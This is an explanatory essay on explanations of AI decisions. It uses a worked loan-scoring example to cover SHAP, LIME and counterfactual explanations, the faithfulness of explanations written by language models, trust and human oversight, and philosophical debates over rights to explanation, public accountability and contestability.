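# Explanations of AI decisions: their effects on public trust, human oversight and civil rights

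## What an AI explanation is and who it is for

To explain an AI decision is to tell a particular person why an AI system, or the organisation that uses it, reached a result. Lenders, employers, universities, welfare agencies and courts use AI systems to score and rank people. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from records of past cases. The resulting model can contain millions of numbers, and even its developers cannot tell from them why a particular person was refused. Computer scientists were already building programs that explained their conclusions in the 1970s. The present field took its name, explainable AI, from a 2016 call for research by DARPA, the US defence research agency, as Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues recount in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026). The word "explanation" now covers several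 different things, which the example of a refused loan can illustrate.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender approves every application that scores at least 50, and computes the score like this:

score = 20 + income in thousands − 5 × missed payments

A loan applicant earns 30,000 and has missed two payments. Her score is 20 + 30 − 10 = 40, so the lender rejects her application, and she asks why.

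One way to explain the result is to work out how much each input contributed to the score. This requires a point of comparison, usually the average applicant. At this lender, the average applicant earns 40,000, has missed no payments and scores 60. The refused applicant scores 20 points lower.

| Input | Applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 40 | +1 | 1 × (30 − 40) = −10 |
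| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | −5 | −5 × (2 − 0) = −10 |

Researchers call this a feature attribution, an explanation that shows how much each input raised or lowered the result. The table is the simplest case of a method called SHAP. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. When a formula only adds up weighted inputs, an input's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

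In most models, the effect of one input depends on the others. Suppose the lender takes off another 10 points whenever an income under 35,000 is combined with any missed payment. The applicant now scores 30. Starting from the average applicant, changing the income first lowers the score by 10 points, and then changing the missed payments lowers it by 20. If the payments are changed first, they account for 10 points and income for 20. SHAP averages over every possible order, which here gives −15 for each input. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the score meets three conditions: the contributions add up to the actual score, an absent input gets zero, and an input's contribution never gets smaller when the model changes to make that input matter more.

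The lender could also answer without attribution: "If you had earned 40,000, or had missed no payments, we would have approved you." Either change brings the original score to exactly 50. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed it for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, using a refused loan as an example. It appeals to lenders because it can keep the formula secret. A decision usually has several counterfactuals. Here, an income of 35,000 with one missed payment would also have scored 50, so somebody has to choose which to put in the letter. Wachter and colleagues suggest considering what the person can change, and this applicant may get a raise but cannot undo last year's missed payments.

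Both answers are correct, but they are not interchangeable. "Income −10, missed payments −10" doesn't show that the threshold is 50, so the applicant could easily conclude that she has 20 points to make up, when she is only 10 short and either change would have been enough.

### From numbers to letters, and from one case to the system

A lender with a one-line formula can publish it, which Tajouri and colleagues call an explanation by design. If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, the explanation has to be worked out afterwards with a separate method and is called post-hoc. LIME, the other common attribution method, works this way. It makes many slightly altered copies of the application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. LIME would come close to recovering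 the invented lender's formula, which is already a weighted sum. For a neural network, it gives an approximation that holds for applications close to this one and perhaps for no others. Post-hoc methods differ considerably in what researchers call faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the result.

Few borrowers can make use of a list of signed numbers, so developers increasingly have a large language model turn the numbers into a letter. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) illustrates the stages with a 22-year-old renter who wanted 3,632 euros for a car and whom a model rated a good risk. The raw attribution is +0.13 for the amount, −0.12 for age and smaller figures for housing, purpose and sex. A plain description puts those figures into sentences. In a narrative, the size of the loan first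 pushes the assessment toward bad risk, and the applicant's youth then pulls it back. The narrative is easier to follow, but it adds a sequence, and nothing in the attribution shows that the model weighed the amount before age.

The letter can also be wrong. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the three largest SHAP values for each of 400 people with an adverse prediction about credit, work or education. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of a factor's influence right 98.6% of the time, while GPT-4o mini, a small and older model, did so 71.2% of the time. Most errors presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) report the same reversal for three of the four factors behind one credit assessment, though this is a single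 audited case and their language model was very small.

Sometimes a language model both makes the assessment and explains it, which leaves no separate attribution to check the explanation against. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead tested whether reading a model's explanation of one case helps predict its decision in a slightly different one, as a faithful explanation should. They tested 18 models, using other language models as the predictors. The explanations eliminated between 11% and 37% of the wrong predictions, but between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. Whether the better results reflect any real self-knowledge is disputed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely, while Mayne and colleagues point out that a model's own explanations improved predictions more than those written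 for it by other models, even stronger ones.

All of these concern one applicant. She might also ask why the bar is at 50 and not 45, or who decided that one missed payment should weigh as much as 5,000 of income. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour across all applicants, for instance by averaging the size of each input's SHAP values. It would show how heavily the lender relies on income in general, but not why that is justified. The applicant could understand exactly how her score was calculated and still think the bar indefensible. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, asks governments for a system-level justification, a public account of why a whole decision system is designed as it is and how it spreads benefits and burdens. Tajouri and colleagues draw the distinction more generally, saying that an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification offers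 reasons meant to make it acceptable.

### Who is asking

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people around an AI system into four groups, based on their knowledge and goals: the developers who build it, the operators who work with its output, the validators who audit it, and the subjects it affects.

Developers want to find faults. They know the technology but often little about lending, and they will accept an explanation that is hard to read if it is detailed and faithful. If well-paid applicants' scores started to fall as their income rose, a developer would want to see that across thousands of cases and trace it to a cause.

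A loan officer who can overrule the score is an overseer, or an operator in Dhar and colleagues' scheme. The officer knows lending, has many files to review, and needs the reasons for the current file's score in a form that helps tell a sound score from a mistaken one. "Missed payments −10" is useful to the officer mainly because it points to a record that somebody can check.

The applicant is the decision subject, the person the lender is deciding about. Kolářová and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, say that such people have a right to understand how the outcome arose and to challenge it. Wachter and colleagues identify three needs: to understand the decision, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what would bring a different result next time. The applicant probably knows little about lending and even less about statistics,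 but she is the only person involved who knows whether the information about her is correct.

Regulators are rarely interested in a single case for its own sake. Like auditors, they need records that let them reconstruct any decision later, and figures that show how the system treats different groups. The public includes people who will never apply for this loan but who have a say in whether lenders or governments should make decisions this way at all. Pamuk argues that the public needs information it can understand about the system as a whole, including its value choices as well as its mechanics.

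These needs compete. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that screens about 4.2 million payments a day for fraud and has a fifth of a second to score and explain each one. Compliance officers and regulators want tamper-evident logs of every blocked payment, while fraud analysts want a few features that help them quickly decide whether to lift a block. The analysts' short list would not satisfy an auditor, but a log entry detailed enough for an audit would slow the analysts down. Using a simpler model does not settle the matter, because a transparent model can fail to meet the recipient's need just as a post-hoc explanation can (*GFGE*, 2026).

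### What people look for in an explanation

Computer scientists designed most of these methods around their own sense of what a good explanation is. Miller (2018) objected to this in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* and drew instead on the social sciences, surveying more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other.

The finding Miller stresses most is that people want contrastive explanations. Someone who asks why a thing happened nearly always means why it happened *rather than* something else. Miller calls this alternative, which often goes unspoken, the foil. The refused applicant may have any of several foils in mind. If she is comparing herself with a neighbour who also missed two payments but got the loan on an income of 40,000, the answer is her income, because the missed payments are the same for both. If she is comparing this refusal with the same lender's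 approval last year, when she had the same income and had not missed any payments, the answer is the missed payments. The same score of 40 has a different correct explanation for each question. An attribution also has a built-in foil, the average applicant, but people refused a loan may not have that comparison in mind. A counterfactual explanation uses approval as its foil, which is likely to be the alternative they are thinking of.

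People also expect an explainer to pick one or two causes of an event out of very many, rather than give its full causal history. Miller says known biases influence this choice. For example, people favour causes that seem abnormal, and they find a cause more satisfying than a statistical regularity, so "applicants like you often default" is a poor answer even when it is true. Explanation is also social. The explainer fits the answer to what the listener already believes, and the listener can ask further questions. A printed refusal letter allows neither. Miller concludes that displaying the causes of a decision differs from explaining it to someone.

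Nearly all of this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller argues that the same preferences carry over to machines, which is a reasonable inference, but the review does not test it. The evidence also describes what people find satisfying, which may differ from what is good for them. A short contrastive answer can please the listener and omit the factor that mattered most. Miller also warns that an explainer who wants to win trust may do better with a persuasive explanation than with the true one, even though the listener only wants to understand.

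### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Organisations often say they explain AI decisions to "build trust", but the phrase conflates trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which can vary independently. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system or an institution. Trustworthiness is whether the system or institution deserves that trust, and reliance is whether the person follows its advice. A loan officer may distrust a credit score but follow it anyway because overruling it takes an hour of paperwork. An applicant may trust a bank whose formula is full of errors. A questionnaire can measure trust and a log of decisions can measure reliance, but assessing trustworthiness requires examining the system.

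The aim for overseers is appropriate reliance, which means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following it when it is wrong is overreliance. Making overseers more sceptical does not necessarily reduce mistakes. Suppose the score points to the wrong decision in 10 of 100 applications. An officer who always follows it makes 10 mistakes. If an explanation makes the officer warier, and the officer overrules 5 wrong scores and 15 right ones, the officer makes 20 mistakes, because 5 wrong scores are still followed and 15 right ones are rejected. If the explanation had led the officer to overrule only the 5 wrong scores, there would have been 5 mistakes. Counting how often people overrule the AI therefore does not measure whether they were right to do so.

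It also matters who is doing the trusting and what they trust. *The Many Facets of Trust in AI* (Knowles, Richards and Kroeger, 2022) reviews the research literature and finds that "trust" is used for different situations. The people trusting might be a system's users, those subject to it, or the bodies that build, buy or regulate it. They might be trusting the technology, the organisation behind it, or the laws and authorities that are supposed to control both. The officer can, at least in principle, stop using a bad tool, but the applicant can't, and "reliance" hardly describes her position. She has to judge whether the lender and the rules around it will treat her properly, and an explanation of one score is weak evidence of that.

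### Oversight and the rights at stake

Human oversight means that a person follows what an AI system does and can correct, overrule or stop it. Tajouri and colleagues note that most so-called decision systems only make recommendations and leave the decision to someone else. Much oversight therefore already exists formally, but in practice the overseer also needs the authority to disagree, the time to review recommendations, and a way to tell good ones from bad. An explanation can help with the last of these.

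Four civil rights are at stake for a person affected by an AI decision, and all of them predate AI. She should be told that a decision was made about her and that an AI system played a part. She should be given reasons, and in most jurisdictions a refused borrower has a legal right to them. She should be able to challenge the decision. She is also owed equal treatment, whatever her sex, race or origin.

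Notice of a decision is of little use without the reasons for it. Pamuk describes a case from March 2025, when the US State Department announced that it would use an AI tool to search foreign students' social media accounts for support of designated terrorist groups, and would revoke visas on that basis. Within a month and a half there were reports of 1,400 revocations. The first notices cited a 1952 immigration statute, and later ones cited only a criminal-records check. The students knew they had lost their visas but had no evidence or grounds to argue against, and the government did not disclose what part the tool played in the decisions.

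Reasons help people challenge a decision because they show where there could be an error. Suppose the two missed payments belong to another customer with the same name. The applicant's true score is then 50, and the statement "with no missed payments we would have approved you" proves that she was refused because of the mix-up. The statement therefore supports contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision as wrong and having it overturned. If the missed payments are hers, the same statement offers only recourse, a way to get a better decision in future by changing her circumstances, on the assumption that the refusal was correct.

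Equal treatment is harder to judge from a single letter. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) counts the exposure of bias among the main benefits of disclosing how a system decides, which is plausible when the disclosure goes to someone who can compare many cases. An applicant's own letter would be just as accurate if the lender's threshold excluded twice as many women as men. Letters can also be less accurate for one group than for another. In data on Saudi employees, Van den Bulck and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini correctly told 70% of the men, but only 37% of the women, whether the most important factor counted for or against them. The prediction model had not used sex as an input, but more of the women had a short work history, which the language model repeatedly mistook for a drawback when it counted in the employee's favour.

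Researchers call explanation sociotechnical because its effect depends on people, organisations and rules as well as the technology, so the same explanation can work differently from one organisation to the next. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) gives the example of an invented salesman, Aziz, whose AI tool suggests a price and lists the features behind it, such as sales targets, costs and what other clients paid. He offers that price and the client walks out. Had he been able to see that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's price, and that a director had sold at a loss because of pandemic budget cuts, he would have had good reason to read the list differently. Knowles and colleagues found research in which workplace norms and relations with coworkers changed how far people relied on AI advice. The same explanation can also lead to different decisions in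 lending. Suppose a loan officer reads "missed payments −10", has twenty minutes for the file and has the authority to approve an applicant who scores 40. She phones the applicant to ask about the payments. At another bank, where every override requires a form and the officer answers personally for any such loan that goes bad, the officer reads the same line and sends the refusal.

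## Arguments about what explanations are owed and whom they empower

An applicant turned down by a bank may feel that it at least owes her its reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, who else could demand reasons, and whether getting them gives her more power or less. Argument can settle some of this, for example by showing that a particular case for explanations supports informing the public but not writing to every applicant. But each of the main arguments also relies on a factual assumption that argument alone can't establish, such as that explanations often expose mistakes or that people act on them.

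### What the person can demand

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to score its schoolteachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to tell them why. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, uses the case to argue that people have a moral right to explanations, whether or not the law gives them one. In outline, the argument is:

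1. People have a weighty interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to put their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and get mistakes corrected.
2. Opaque decisions threaten this interest in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as welfare agencies and courts.
3. Explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do.
4. Decision-makers can provide explanations at a cost that nobody could reasonably object to.
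5. People therefore have a right to explanations from these institutions.

Few would deny that people have an interest in knowing the reasons for decisions made about them, and this interest is not specific to AI. Vredenburgh opens with the example of Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest, try and execute a man who never learns the charge.

It is less obvious that explanations do better than the alternatives. Sometimes a piece of evidence seems to be enough to challenge a decision. In 2012 and 2013, Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest score, on a personality test. Behm had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, complained to the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, even though no employer had explained its decision. Vredenburgh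 replies that most people in Behm's position do not have a lawyer for a father and would not have seen a red score as a sign of discrimination. To see that, they would need to know why the employer thinks the score matters. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about how people would use information, and Behm's case could also support providing free lawyers.

Vredenburgh argues that a simple explanation may leave out what a person needs, while a detailed one may be useless to anyone without training. Tailoring explanations to each person would solve both problems but would be very expensive. Vredenburgh therefore defends a narrower right, under which institutions owe people an outline of the rules and the reasons for them, along with general information about what produces the outcomes the rules reward (for instance, what tends to help borrowers repay). Institutions also owe people free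 access to an expert who can help them, such as a caseworker.

People sometimes need only an outline of how a system works to challenge its decisions. An automated Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments calculated debts as if people earned the same amount every fortnight, so it sent debt notices to seasonal workers who owed nothing. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could show that their debts were wrong without knowing how the agency had handled their own file.

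An institution that uses a machine-learning model has no such formula to publish. The outline has to come from a simpler model that approximates the real one, and it may be right about most applicants but wrong about the one who is asking. Vredenburgh accepts this and makes the standard of explanation depend on the stakes. If a high-stakes decision imposes a harm or withholds something people are entitled to, the institution may not use a procedure they have no chance of understanding. For other benefits, a rougher explanation is enough.

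Other philosophers reject the right altogether. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that anyone can extract the required explanations from automated systems, and suggests judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that the right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or a poor way to get what its defenders want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies. They concede that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think this happens too rarely to support a right.

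Taylor's objection is strongest against demands to know what went on inside the model. An institution can state its rules and purposes whatever software it runs, but it may have no reason to offer for a pattern the software found by itself. The claim about rarity is harder to assess, because mistakes that only an explanation would reveal go uncounted where nobody gives explanations. Testing the claim would require explaining a large sample of decisions and counting how many were wrong.

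### What the public can demand

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community and only secondarily to the person concerned. This argument starts from power:

1. Organisations that use AI to govern, by setting, applying and enforcing an institution's rules, have power over people who have no such power over them.
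2. However good its results, governing power is acceptable only if its holders follow proper procedures and have a right to hold it.
3. They meet these standards only if reasonably competent citizens can find out that they do.
4. Citizens can find this out only if the powerful can explain their decisions.
5. The powerful therefore owe the community explanations.

Lazar argues for a publicity requirement, which demands that citizens be able to find out whether someone has authority over them. He defends it with an imagined case. A town decides to appoint 100 special constables to issue fines. A computer picks them at random and in secret, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, a stranger who claims to be a constable orders you to pick up rubbish you did not drop. Lazar thinks the stranger has no authority over you even if the computer did choose them, because authority consists partly in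 people being able to recognise it.

One could answer that the constable has authority and merely can't prove it, much as a judge who loses the letter of appointment is still a judge. Lazar goes further and says that people who can't tell whether an institution treats them as equals are, for that reason, not being treated as equals. Some readers will find this too strong, but the conclusion can stand without it. Citizens who can't see how officials use their power can't hold them to account for misusing it, which is already a serious objection to governing in secret.

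The resulting duty differs from Vredenburgh's in several ways. The organisation does not have to write to every applicant, as long as those in charge could explain a decision if asked. The explanation can often cover the system as a whole. It need not cover the model's mathematics, but it should state which rules and data the organisation used, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, which people made the important choices, and who authorised them.

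Online copyright enforcement shows why authorisation matters. Governments have left much of this work to the large platforms, which remove too much material because they want to avoid liability. Lazar says the platforms are in effect rewriting copyright law without authorisation. The example also suggests that the argument applies best to bodies such as welfare agencies and dominant platforms, which govern people in Lazar's sense. It is hard to say the same of one small lender among many.

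The two arguments can even lead to different conclusions about who has been wronged. If an unauthorised system refuses someone for good reasons, Lazar thinks that person may have no valid complaint, although their fellow citizens do. Vredenburgh would still say that the institution owed the person an explanation.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The best-known case against requiring explanations comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and it took trials to show that some treatments with excellent theories behind them did harm. The philosopher Alex John London concludes that tested accuracy should come first when knowledge of causes is this incomplete. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, reports two arguments for this view: people are poor at explaining their own decisions,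 so it is odd to demand more of machines, and choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain leaves some patients undiagnosed and sends others for needless tests.

Defenders of this position have called the preference for explainable systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, answer that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers have good reason to respect that preference. The preference matters most if it affects whether doctors use a system, since even a very accurate tool has no benefit if they ignore it.

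In a different reply, Lazar argues that the medical case has three features that are often missing elsewhere. Researchers can test a diagnostic tool in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. By contrast, when a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts another arrest, nobody will ever know what that defendant would have done if released. Lending falls in between. A bank learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but it never learns whether the people asking for reasons, those it refused, would have repaid theirs. Lazar's reply is compatible with London's argument about medicine, but it makes that argument hard to apply to courts and banks.

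Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter, and tries to show that they still support giving explanations. Since a person usually makes the final decision, the relevant accuracy is that of the person and the AI system combined. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time, while those who could see the output of a system that was 86% accurate were right 53.9% of the time, largely because they stuck to their first answer when the system disagreed. Deferring too much to a system also does harm. In another study, professional recruiters chose candidates less well with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

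Mistakes also have to be corrected. A person can sometimes contest a decision by pointing to faulty data, but to contest faulty reasoning, she needs to know what the reasoning was. To stop an error from recurring, developers need to know what caused it. Buijsman concludes that an accurate but opaque system can produce worse decisions over time than its test results would lead people to expect.

However, the fact that people do badly with unexplained systems doesn't show that they would do better with explained ones. In several studies, feature attributions and counterfactuals improved people's decisions little or not at all. Buijsman responds that participants in such studies did not understand the system any better, so the studies provide little evidence about the effects of real understanding. That is fair, but the claim is then about explanations that researchers mostly don't yet know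 how to produce. Explanations designed to make a particular answer easy to check have produced a few encouraging results. Buijsman also concedes that if an opaque system leads to better results when people use it, the outcome-based argument gives no reason to reject it.

The resulting proposal is to make sure someone can explain the *decision*, even if nobody can explain the AI system. One health insurer's software screens claims and pays the high-scoring ones automatically. Employees assess the rest without AI help, so a person can explain every rejection to the claimant. Our lender could similarly approve the best applications automatically and give the others to officers who do not see the score.

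This would avoid many of the problems with opaque refusals, but the software would still decide who gets money at once and who has to wait for an examination, and it could make women wait more often than men. Officers might also guess that an application was sent to them because the software had flagged it as doubtful.

### Who gains power

Vredenburgh and Lazar both expect explanations to give people some control over institutions. Pamuk asks whether they really do, and separates a person's power *to* get what she wants from an institution's power *over* her. An explanation can increase both at once. The argument about counterfactuals goes like this:

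1. From a counterfactual, a person learns what change would bring a better decision, but not how the system works or whether it is reliable.
2. Many different changes would usually be enough, and the institution or its software selects the ones she hears about.
3. If she badly needs the result, she has little choice but to make the change.
4. An institution that can alter people's behaviour like this has power over them.

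Suppose a child protection agency used a risk model and told parents what they would have to change to keep their child. They might have to be punctual for appointments, stop drinking, get psychiatric treatment or even move house. They would almost certainly try, even if the advice made no sense to them. Pamuk grants that such parents gain a way to keep their child, but argues that "empowering subjection is still subjection". When people comply, they also make the model's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

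One objection is that the agency already had this power. It could take the child whether or not it explained itself, and parents who have to guess its criteria are surely no freer. Pamuk can reply that parents who are guessing at least choose what to change, while instructions leave that choice to the agency. That difference is real, but it is smaller if the agency offers several options and explains the rule behind them.

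Pamuk also overstates how little the recipient of a counterfactual explanation can do with it. Pamuk says the recipient can only decide whether to act on it, but the recipient can also use it to expose an error, as with the missed payments that belonged to another customer. The argument is strongest when the facts are right and the suggested changes would intrude deeply on someone's private life.

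Publishing technical details about the model creates a different dependence, because most people need someone to interpret a list of parameters or SHAP values for them. Officials often don't understand the systems either and hire outside specialists, frequently from the company that built the software. Pamuk points out that these specialists choose what to emphasise and what to leave out, although voters can't remove them and their interests may differ from the public's. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania was unusually open about its child-welfare tool, but researchers still disagreed over whether the tool was biased, and there was no public process for settling the matter.

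In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) had criticised transparency more generally. People tend to assume that seeing a system lets them understand it, and that understanding it lets them govern it. Ananny and Crawford question both steps. They set out ten limitations of the transparency ideal and doubt that opening the "black box" would be enough even if it were possible. Pamuk draws on them to argue that disclosure achieves little where citizens cannot penalise officials, and adds that it can create a new group of powerful people. These criticisms do not justify secrecy, because experts with access to a model can find errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and Pamuk agrees that citizens are better off with technical disclosure than with nothing.

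Pamuk's own proposal is system-level justification, which would require officials to defend in public what they set the system to optimise, how and how well its developers trained it, and how it affects society, including who gains and who loses. Our lender would have to defend its decision to minimise defaults rather than, say, lend to as many reliable people as possible. It would also have to publish how many creditworthy applicants it turns away and from which groups. Borrowers could form an opinion on the lender's goal and its results without knowing statistics.

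Pamuk thinks that Lazar relies too much on established requirements, such as non-discrimination and proper authorisation, as the standard by which the public should judge the answers. In Pamuk's view, a new machine-learning system creates winners and losers much as a new budget does, so citizens should argue politically about whether the result is fair. The two views overlap, because Lazar also wants officials to reveal the value judgements built into a system so that citizens can object to them. The views differ when a government follows every existing rule and people still find the outcome unjust.

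### Revoked visas and lowered grades

Pamuk applies the three kinds of explanation to "Catch and Revoke", the US policy of using AI to screen foreign students' social media posts. All three explanations are hypothetical.

A student given a counterfactual explanation would learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases, such as "from the river to the sea". The explanation would come too late to help her, but other students would know what not to write. The government would gain influence over their speech without having to defend the policy.

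In a technical disclosure, the government would name the type of language model and list the phrases the model weighted most heavily. If the list included verses from the Quran, people would suspect bias, but they could not tell whether the model treated the verses as suspicious in themselves or only in particular contexts. They would have to ask experts, who might not know either.

A system-level justification would address the choices people made. How did the developers define "pro-Hamas" or "antisemitic", and what examples did they use? Did they look for support of all terrorist groups or only one? Are students from some countries more likely to lose their visas? How many innocent students were officials prepared to expel to catch one real sympathiser? The public can debate these questions, and the answers would give people grounds to object to discrimination or limits on free speech.

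This account of what the public would want to know is convincing, but less so as protection for the students, who can't vote in US elections. The government could answer every question, win majority approval and carry on. The duty Lazar describes has a similar weakness, since officials owe it mainly to the political community that authorises them. Foreigners benefit if a court or enough citizens take their side.

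In the United Kingdom, the public did get an account of a system's design. The pandemic led the government to cancel the 2020 A-levels, the exams that largely decide university admission in England. An algorithm assigned grades instead, using each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of the students. The algorithm raised the same issues even though it did not use machine learning.

A much simplified example shows how the grading method could hurt a good student. Suppose that 10% of a school's past chemistry students got an A. If 20 students take chemistry this year, the top two in the ranking get an A, and the third gets a B, however good she is. If none of the school's past students got an A, nobody gets one this year. In practice, almost 40% of students received lower grades than they had expected, and strong students at large state schools suffered most.

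A counterfactual explanation would have been almost useless here. In the simplified version, the third student would have learned that she needed to rank second, which would only have pushed a classmate down to a B. A list of variables and weights would have shown that the size of the school mattered, but not whether it should have.

According to Pamuk, the most effective explanation was the government's account of its aims, which were to prevent grade inflation and keep results in line with earlier years. People could trace the treatment of state schools back to those choices. People protested, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department both resigned. In Pamuk's reading, the algorithm was properly authorised and broke no discrimination law, so Lazar's criteria would have given no grounds to condemn it, but the public condemned it for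 favouring private schools.

The episode shows that a public can contest an algorithm on grounds that the law does not recognise. It is weaker evidence that the government's justification prompted the protests. Students knew what grades they had expected and received, and could compare results with friends at other schools, so there might have been protests even if the government had explained nothing. To tell whether the justification mattered, one would need to trace what protesters knew and when, or compare the episode with similar failures in which officials stayed silent.

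### What is left for the individual

When a grading decision affects a large share of a year group, students and their parents can protest in large numbers. A single student whose teacher entered the wrong rank would be protesting alone, and a debate about grade inflation would not help her. Our loan applicant would be in the same position if the bank had confused her with another customer. Even if the lender could defend its threshold, its data and its effects on different groups very well in public, it would still have refused her because of someone else's missed payments.

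Buijsman makes this point about proposals to publish a system's goals, performance and safeguards without explaining its individual outputs. Such proposals let people challenge the system, but a system can be acceptable overall and still make mistakes about individuals. Pamuk does not claim otherwise, and presents political accountability as a supplement to challenges in court. But a person going to court needs facts about her own case, which a system-level justification does not contain. On its own, that justification therefore leaves her without a remedy.

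Vredenburgh's free experts could pursue each applicant's case and also inform the public about patterns across cases. One rejected applicant can't tell from her own letter whether a personality test discriminates, but an adviser who hears from 200 rejected applicants may notice that many have the same diagnosis, and can then demand that the employers justify the test.

These arguments assume that someone can act on an explanation. Vredenburgh acknowledges that explaining why an agency stopped a benefit can't restore it unless there is an appeals process, and an appeals process is of little use to people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal. Explanations given to the public depend on what Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom*, call a critical audience. They think nobody can hold algorithms to account without one. Pamuk agrees and adds that citizens need effective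 ways to sanction officials. Whether a particular country or agency meets these conditions is an empirical question.

### Distrusting a system that comes with explanations

Some people may still distrust an institution that does all this. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) relays a view from critical research on AI ethics that people who have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion may be rational to distrust an AI system, even one that complies with every formal principle. Organisations tend to treat such distrust as a misunderstanding that better communication could clear up.

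Some simple probability shows how that could be. Suppose that 95% of fair lenders give refused applicants a plausible explanation, and that 80% of discriminating lenders do too, because a plausible reason is easy to find. One applicant has always had good experiences with banks and thinks it 80% likely that this lender is fair. After reading a plausible letter, she should raise that to 83%:

(0.8 × 0.95) ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83

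Another applicant has watched banks turn away her family for years and starts at 30%. The same letter should raise her estimate to only 34%. Both applicants have reasoned correctly, and the letter barely changes either one's estimate because a discriminating lender could easily have written it.

Now suppose that an independent auditor examines the lender, using a test that 95% of fair lenders but only 10% of discriminating ones would pass. If this lender passes, the second applicant should raise her probability that it is fair from 30% to 80%. She needs evidence that an unfair institution would find hard to produce.

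The calculation shows that distrust can be rational. Whether a particular person's distrust is rational depends on whether 30% was a reasonable starting point, and so on how the lender and others like it have treated people in the past. The calculation also doesn't show how people actually respond to explanations. Amugongo and colleagues believe that trust grows out of long relationships, and they draw on the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu to argue that developers should involve communities throughout the making of a system. Such involvement might give people better evidence than a letter does, or it might only make them feel better about the institution. If a lender raised the second applicant's trust to 80% just by writing a warmer letter, she would trust it more than her evidence justified.

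## Technical tests of what explanations can show

A letter refusing a loan is weak evidence that the lender is fair if an unfair lender could easily have written the same letter. Another question is whether an applicant could use a completely true letter to prove that the decision was wrong or that the lender discriminates. Researchers can answer such questions without studying readers, by working out what follows logically from an explanation or by testing models under controlled conditions. The answers apply to lawyers and statisticians as much as to laypeople, but they don't show what people do with the explanations they get.

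### What makes a decision wrong

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) look for errors that a decision-maker would have to admit by its own standards. A lender, for example, wants to lend to people who will repay, so its decision is *normatively correct* if it approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

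A lender can't know in advance whether an applicant will repay, so it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying and sets a threshold. Suppose p(x) is the true share of people with features x who repay, and τ is the threshold. The *epistemically correct* decision, meaning the right one given those features, is to approve whenever p(x) is above τ. In practice the lender has only a model's estimate of p(x), based on the features in its records, so either the model or the records can introduce an error.

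Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment, and 85 of every 100 people with the applicant's income and payment history would repay. Refusing all 100 is epistemically correct but normatively wrong in 85 cases, and the applicant may well be one of those 85. She could argue that 90% is too strict, but that would be an objection to the lender's policy, and Freiesleben and colleagues deal only with mistakes in carrying the policy out.

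They rank the grounds for a challenge on four levels, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Level | What the evidence shows | What can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision is wrong about this person | Relevant facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is wrong given this person's true features | Incorrect data, or conflicting predictions from equally good models |
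| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar features | Counterfactual explanations, Anchors |
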